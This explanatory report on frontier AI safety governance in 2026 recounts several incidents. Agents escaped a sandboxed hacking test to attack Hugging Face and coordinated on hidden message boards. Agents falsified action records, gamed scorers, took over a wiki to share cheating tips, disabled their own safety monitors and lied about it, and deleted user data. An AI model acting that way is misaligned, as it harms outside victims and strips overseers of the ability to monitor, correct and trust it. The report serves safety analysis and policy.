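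The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European law, mainly covers models it has released. It applies to models inside the company only in some cases, when they might get around human oversight.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) described a process for taking a model from training to release. During research, OpenAI confines the model to sandboxes and now believes it should have no live internet access. The model must pass one safety review before employees can use it internally and another before it is released to the public. OpenAI relies most on sandboxes and monitors at the start, when it knows least about whether the model will behave well, and relies more on the model's own good behaviour as the model gains wider access.

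This comes closer to the continuous safety case that Feakins and colleagues want. However, OpenAI says only that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions. The layers could also fail together if a model learned to leave its real plans out of its written reasoning, because OpenAI uses that reasoning as evidence both to judge the model's behaviour before release and to monitor it afterwards.

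In September, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra before release after tests showed that it was more deceptive about its own actions than its predecessor and more inclined to go beyond what users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the findings to *The Wall Street Journal*. The tests affected the decision to release the model, though OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra and so already had a new model to sell.

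### A shared limit on capability

A company that pauses alone may lose customers to competitors that continue. On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed common thresholds in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Each developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before its models crossed the next threshold. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would depend on whether developers could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. The proposal built on an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published eight days earlier.

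OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by *perplexity*, which describes how well a model predicts text. Models read text in pieces called tokens, usually words or parts of words. If a model gives the correct tokens in a passage the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1 in 4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity.

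Developers can measure how well a model predicts text throughout training with little computation, but they cannot easily compare the results between models. Two models that each give a passage a probability of 1 in 2³⁰⁰ predict it equally well, but if one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their perplexities are 2³, or 8, and 2², or 4. Developers could correct for this by using the same passages and counting letters instead of tokens, but they would also have to make sure that the passages were not in any model's training data.

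According to Infocom, a Greek technology publication that cites TechCrunch, Pachocki acknowledged that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect improvements from letting a model reason step by step. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ greatly in what they can do, so OpenAI would add other tests. Infocom also reports that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, because the figures come from the company's own code.

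The proposal left open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have. Mowshowitz's newsletter had reported in September that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to form a standards body by early 2027. Anthropic had meanwhile delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, and said the decision was unrelated to any security incident.

### What a machine is supposed to do

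In 2021 Joshua Achiam, who later became OpenAI's head of mission alignment, complained that people worried about human extinction from AI were rejecting other engineers' established safety practices wholesale. He called this one of the dumbest mistakes a group of very smart people had ever made. In 2022 he urged them to write a specification of several hundred pages describing how an AI system should behave in different settings and how much error was tolerable.

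Steven Byrnes, a physicist and AI safety researcher, replied in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* He had worked at an engineering firm where colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and a sensor for the Parker Solar Probe, a NASA spacecraft that flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. They knew exactly what each device had to do and what heat, vibration and radiation it would face. They understood each device well enough to predict its performance from its parts, and they compared those predictions with detailed test measurements. The sensor worked the first time it reached the Sun, although nobody could have tested it there beforehand.

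Byrnes thinks developers of a very capable AI would lack the starting point for all this. Suppose someone wants an AI to found and run a company as successful as Amazon. In 1994 nobody could have written down what Jeff Bezos should do each day, because he and his employees later invented new kinds of business. An AI that could do the same would be valuable because its owners could not specify its work in advance.

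The lack of a specification weakens most of the methods in this section. Analysts need to know what counts as a failure to use FMEA, and how often failures occur to use PRA. A language model has billions of numerical values instead of parts with known failure rates, and retraining changes its behaviour. An analyst could complete every table and wrongly conclude that the risk is low, as the Nimrod's engineers did.

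Byrnes argues that it is not enough to specify only what the AI must not do, because a capable AI that obeyed only the letter of the prohibitions would find loopholes in any list. If developers could make it obey the spirit, "Don't do bad things" would work as well as 300 pages. He says nobody knows how to guarantee either kind of obedience.

He also doubts that good results in one setting will carry over to another. A car that works 99.99 per cent of the time on a warm, dry indoor track might hardly work at all at high speed in cold rain. Testers can try the car in the rain, but they cannot safely test an untrusted AI by giving it real power.

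Byrnes still considers the methods of high-reliability engineering the bare minimum for getting something right the first time in a new situation, and he blames AI companies for racing ahead without them. He and Achiam agree that AI needs much more rigorous engineering, but disagree about whether a longer specification would help to provide it.

Current AI systems lend Achiam some support. One reader of the essay pointed out that companies already write long specifications for chatbots, on topics such as medical advice and biological weapons. Another suggested treating a data centre full of AI agents like an organisation of imperfect people, in which some catch others' mistakes. But copies of one model share the same training, so they may all miss the same danger, just as identical backup pumps can all stop in one power cut.

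A third reader recommended STPA because its users do not need to specify everything a system should do. They name the outcomes they want to prevent, then look for the conditions that could lead to them. OpenAI's rule against live internet access during training works this way. Engineers can state the rule in one sentence and test it without knowing the model's goals, because they enforce it with barriers around the model instead of relying on the model to obey. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to get past those barriers, but a later model may find a way out that all of them missed.

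## What developers have learned from AI incidents, 2020 to 2026

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents got past the barriers around a test and attacked another company. By then, researchers had been collecting public records of AI accidents for nearly six years. Those records mostly covered products already in use, so they gave developers little warning of an accident that began inside a laboratory.

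### What public databases count

The AI Incident Database, which opened in November 2020, records events in which an AI system allegedly harmed people, property or the environment, or nearly did. Anyone can submit a news article or other public report. Editors check the submissions and group those about the same event into one entry. By 2026 the database held more than 1,300 incidents, including fatal crashes of self-driving cars and wrongful arrests after faulty face recognition.

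The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a more automated monitor. Its software gathers and summarises press articles, then labels each event an "incident" if it caused harm or a "hazard" if it plausibly could. One entry, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), records complaints from several developers that the model had deleted their data without permission. According to the entry, OpenAI had warned of such risks beforehand. A company could use this entry to decide against giving the model access to its only copy of a database, but not to calculate how often the model deletes data, because nobody counted the developers who had no trouble.

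An accident rate needs that second number. Governments can compare road deaths with miles driven, but no public body counts the tasks that AI systems perform. The number of entries also depends on what journalists choose to cover. Suppose that AI systems carry out 1 billion tasks in a year and cause 1,000 accidents, and that the press reports 2 per cent of them. The following year they carry out 4 billion tasks and cause 2,000 accidents, and the press, now more interested, reports 5 per cent:

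| | Accidents per million tasks | Database entries |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 / 1,000 = 1 | 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 |
| Second year | 2,000 / 4,000 = 0.5 | 2,000 × 0.05 = 100 |

The database would show five times as many incidents although the accident rate had halved.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues for better reporting, drawing partly on Perrow's theory of normal accidents. It also argues that audits before release may not prevent every incident, because a model may show new abilities only after release and because people use it in so many fields that the harm can take many forms. The paper focuses mostly on what happens after release, but several of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened during training and testing, where at first only the developer could see them.

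### Seven weeks of warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a closed environment where the company was testing their hacking skills. They broke into Hugging Face's systems, took passwords and some private data, and gained control of part of OpenAI's research network.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked it, as a customer, whether the intruders had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July one of OpenAI's security tools raised an alert, because the agents had by then begun attacking OpenAI's own network. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords that the agents had collected. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel these passwords, Hugging Face already had, because its attacker had used them.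 OpenAI announced on 21 July that it was responsible for the break-in.

OpenAI could have found out much earlier. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists several signs that its staff saw before the attack:

| Date | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent used an improvised message board, and agents reached the internet against the rules | Leaders who handled the July alert did not understand that agents were communicating |
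| 27 June | An alert led to agents misusing an internal service during a hacking test | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of that service | Staff rebuilt it, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |

On 5 July OpenAI's engineers replaced the damaged service, which closed the route the agents had used. The engineers did not change the model that had damaged the service, and the agents still tended to look for a route. By 8 July the agents had found new ways to reach the internet and exchange messages. OpenAI had trained the main model during the weeks when agents were using the earlier message board, and it later found that training had rewarded such behaviour.

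According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on these signs. The company accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

OpenAI had handled another warning better. Earlier in 2026 it let a few staff use an unreleased model that could work on its own for very long periods, and it monitored the model. In a passage that thezvi quotes, OpenAI says the model behaved in unwanted ways that the company's tests had not revealed. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on that behaviour, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access. Because the model had few users and was being monitored, OpenAI could correct the behaviour before the model did serious damage.

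### What outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited three outsiders to study the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and took no payment.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their access in unusual detail. They read from about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning and from 1.2 million message-board entries, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model, which OpenAI had made inaccessible.

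OpenAI chose the period the investigators would study and agreed on seven questions with them. The investigation did not cover the warnings in May, the later attack on OpenAI's network, the safeguards or the planned corrections. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It removed some details of how it had trained the main model, but the investigators said it removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

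They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and wrong, and a few refused to take part.

Most of the agents on the message board had tasks they could not complete. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those tasks made up 93 per cent of the ones that agents discussed. An unsolved task was therefore

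(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved.

The agents could already produce the answers by cheating, but they believed that an automatic scorer would check how they had got them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on their search for solutions. If Wijk and colleagues are right, hiding the answers better would not by itself remove the agents' reason to attack. OpenAI's scorer did not check how the agents had got their answers, so the attack did not improve their scores. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

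The investigators could not fully trust their evidence because an AI agent, unlike an aircraft with a flight recorder, may be able to change the record of what it did. In about 7 per cent of the records, agents had falsified some of their own actions, apparently as small tests of a way to fool the scorer. The investigators found no case of agents using this to deceive people, but could not rule out that they had missed one.

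The investigators also had far too much material to read in six days, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. About 5 per cent of the agents involved in the attack had run on that model. Wijk and colleagues report that the model made errors and often accepted the point of view of the agents it was studying. They say it could also have misled them deliberately without their noticing.

According to The Decoder, METR had earlier said that a fuller investigation would involve tracing misbehaviour to particular training runs, asking whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and judging whether the developer's corrections dealt with the cause. METR thought this could take weeks or months. For the attack on Hugging Face, only OpenAI has publicly answered the questions about training and corrections.

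### The corrections and the pause

In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company called the attack a "warning shot" and described its changes:

| What went wrong | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|
| No monitor was reading the agents' written reasoning | Monitors must now do so whenever GPT-5.6 Sol or a more capable model uses tools in training or tests |
| Staff let a suspicious test continue | For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false |
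| Agents reached the internet through a shared service | OpenAI removed that service from the test environment and is adding separate layers of isolation |
| Agents kept working on impossible tasks | New training rewards them for stopping or asking for help |
| Agents followed instructions from other agents | New training teaches them to distrust unauthorised instructions |

OpenAI already used some of these protections for its customers. In preliminary experiments after the attack, agents were more than 100 times less likely to break into surrounding systems when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards because it could not measure how well a model hacks if the model refuses to do it. That reason does not apply to a monitor that only reads the agents' reasoning and alerts staff, which need not affect the test result.

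The company says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But its researchers improved the monitoring after studying this attack, so detecting it is an easier test than detecting a failure they haven't seen before.

OpenAI stopped using the main model on 25 July. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold longer, until 28 August, according to OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra*. Sam Altman told the journalist Alex Heath, whom thezvi quotes, that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment" and that it was a good time to slow down.

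NASA did not fly a crew until 21 months after the Apollo 1 fire, and regulators kept the Boeing 737 MAX grounded for 20 months. OpenAI can change software much faster than engineers can rebuild a spacecraft, and nobody died in the attack. But OpenAI alone decided when it had done enough, and it resumed some work while other parts of its research network still needed improvements.

### Had anyone foreseen the danger?

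People had foreseen most of the factors behind the incident. About ten years earlier, OpenAI had published an example of a game-playing program that collected points in an unintended way. The hacking test's creators had warned that some of its tasks might be impossible. OpenAI had put the agents in a closed environment because it knew a capable hacker could do damage outside one.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also described a similar ability. Under the framework, a model reaches the Critical level for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. At that level, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Platformer thought the attack seemed to fit the description and asked whether the model qualified, but OpenAI did not answer at the time. A threshold protects people only if the developer measures the model's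 ability before the model uses it, and here the agents attacked Hugging Face during the measurement.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* treats such an event as something that was obviously coming. That is fair as a general prediction, but engineers could not have used it to foresee that hundreds of agents would turn an internal service into a meeting place. OpenAI's staff had seen the agents do this in May, however, and for the next seven weeks the company needed people to connect what they had already seen more than it needed new predictions.

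### The escape of 20 September and the disabled monitors

The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped the run and later paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

The company had promised stricter control of internet access only 25 days earlier, so its barriers were still incomplete. But it responded more cautiously than on 27 June, when staff let a suspicious test continue. The August corrections seem to have improved the company's response to an escape more than its containment, though a single case is weak evidence.

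In October OpenAI also found a weakness in its monitoring. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two incidents during internal coding jobs. An agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app, and on 3 October it took this instruction as permission to switch off alerts meant for the security team. On 6 October a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it had not.

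OpenAI had also seen several agents launch software with monitoring switched off. It could not yet tell whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tended to avoid being monitored. Ghaffary (2026) reports in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* that the company planned further reviews and stricter requirements.

The answer makes a large difference to how well the monitors work. Suppose that a monitor catches 99 per cent of dangerous actions while it is running, and that agents switch it off by accident in 2 per cent of jobs, whether or not those jobs are dangerous. It then catches

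0.98 × 0.99 ≈ 97 per cent

of dangerous actions overall. If agents tend to switch it off when they are about to do something forbidden, and do so in half of those cases, it catches only

0.50 × 0.99 ≈ 50 per cent

A monitor is not an independent layer of protection if the agent it watches can disable it. Developers can prevent this by running the monitor where the agent cannot change it.

### How long outsiders waited to hear

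OpenAI announced its part in the attack on Hugging Face one day after discovering it. Astral Codex Ten offers a generous reading, that the company deserves credit for speaking up, and a suspicious one, that it confessed because the police were already investigating. If the suspicious reading is right, similar incidents with no outside victim could have stayed secret.

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over DSEwiki, a dormant German website for software developers, and used it to trade tips on cheating in their tests. Outside researchers found about 17,000 posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the site's history and published their findings on 4 September.

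OpenAI admitted the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. Reuters reported that company officials had known about it. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI accepted that its disclosure practices "need to expand" and said that AI developers had no clear standard for reporting misalignment.

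OpenAI proposed a reporting process on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Employees can flag strange behaviour, and safety and alignment staff decide whether to investigate it and tell the public. The staff can publish a case before they know its cause. OpenAI released six cases with the framework. In one, an unreleased model wrote instructions telling an agent to ignore OpenAI's rules and hide its cheating. In others, models concealed mistakes from users or put files on the public internet without permission.

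The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI did not present the six cases as a complete list or as evidence of how often its models misbehave. Like entries in the public databases, the cases are examples of what can happen and are of little use for estimating frequency.

Other developers were also slow to disclose incidents. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. The Indian Express reports that Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI also reported incidents months late. The Australian government learned only in September of a June incident involving the online portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

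| Incident | When it happened | When outsiders learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 21 July (OpenAI's role) | 8 days |
| OpenAI's agents disable monitoring | 3 and 6 October 2026 | 20 October | 14 to 17 days |
| Medicare portal | June 2026 | September | About 3 months |
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations | From April 2026 | 30 July | Up to about 4 months |
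| OpenAI's agents put work files on the internet | April 2026 | 16 September | About 5 months |
| OpenAI's model uploads a file so that it can cite it | October 2025 | 16 September 2026 | About 11 months |

The delays include the time developers took to notice what had happened. The two October cases aren't known to have harmed any outsiders, yet OpenAI published them within about two weeks, which suggests the framework sped up disclosure. The table can't include incidents that developers never found or never disclosed, and according to Interconnects, there have probably been more of both.

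### What the law requires

Three legal systems require developers of the most capable models to report some incidents. Each sets a deadline that starts when the developer learns of the incident:

| Law | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | Duty since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
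| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The EU has a separate reporting duty for makers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Legislators have postponed the main rules for those systems until December 2027, according to The National Law Review.

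These laws mostly cover serious harm and leave out many near misses. California counts loss of control of a model as an incident if it causes death or injury. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue about whether the attack on Hugging Face qualifies. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the agents' posts on DSEwiki don't fit cleanly into any of the European categories either.

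The deadlines also do not specify when a company counts as knowing about an incident. One team at OpenAI saw forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July alert did not understand what the agents were doing. If a deadline starts only when senior managers understand an incident, a company with poor internal communication gets more time.

European reports go to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, and the public does not see them. California also keeps individual reports out of its public records, though the state must publish anonymized summaries starting in 2027. Secrecy protects security details and may encourage fuller reports, but it also prevents other developers from learning from a report unless a regulator passes the warning on.

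The AI industry has drafted its own exchange, called SAFE, to share such warnings. It is modelled on aviation, with reporting deadlines and confidentiality rules, but it gives no legal protection to companies that report. OpenAI has asked for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. Its head of global affairs made the request in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) and promised to support state laws until Congress acts. When OpenAI published its September framework, it said it was also working on ways to report incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express.

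### How this compares with aviation

Altman named aviation as his model, and its system has four features that AI developers could copy:

| | American aviation | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsion | Operators must report accidents and some serious incidents, while pilots report most near misses by choice | Developers must report some serious incidents in the EU and California, while they report most near misses by choice |
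| Protection of reporters | The FAA waives penalties for many honest mistakes | California protects some employees from retaliation, but companies get no similar waiver |
| Independent investigators | Congress gave the NTSB the power to investigate | Outsiders depend mainly on the developer's permission |
| Power to order corrections | The FAA can ground aircraft | The European Commission can demand changes or restrict a model, while California relies mainly on fines |

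Compulsion is the smallest difference between incident reporting in aviation and in AI, because aviation also learns a great deal from voluntary reports. But NASA receives those reports from thousands of pilots who work for many employers. Only a handful of companies can see what happens inside frontier AI laboratories, and if one doesn't report its own tests, outsiders may hear nothing about them. A rule requiring developers to report harmless escapes would therefore add more than a similar rule for pilots. Regulators would have to define an escape narrowly enough to avoid thousands of trivial reports.

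Aviation's protection for people who report their own mistakes is harder to copy. When a pilot reports a wrong turn, waiving the penalty usually helps the pilot more than it harms the public. An AI company might use a similar waiver to escape responsibility for careless testing. But without any protection, a frank report can help someone build a case against its author. The Next Web says 15 American states demanded that companies preserve evidence about the attack on Hugging Face, and that California's attorney general was reportedly investigating. Lawmakers could protect the employee who reports a problem without protecting the company. Or they could keep the report out of court while still allowing a case based on other evidence.

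AI is furthest behind in independent investigation. Hassan Shahidi, who heads the Flight Safety Foundation, told The Straits Times (*AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*) that aviation's practice of investigating without assigning blame is particularly relevant to AI. Wijk and colleagues took much the same approach, but OpenAI decided which weeks they could study and could cut non-public material from their report. The NTSB can examine an airline's maintenance records or the FAA's decisions if the evidence leads there. An equivalent body for AI would need access to training records and the models involved, and staff who could analyse millions of messages without relying on a model that took part in the incident.

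The European Commission already has the legal power to order corrections, but it has been able to enforce its rules only since August 2026, so there is little experience of how it will use that power. When a model is under test, the developer can act much faster than any regulator, because it can stop a run within minutes. But stopping a run delays the developer's own work, and the developer also judges whether the alarm is serious. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff judged that it was not.
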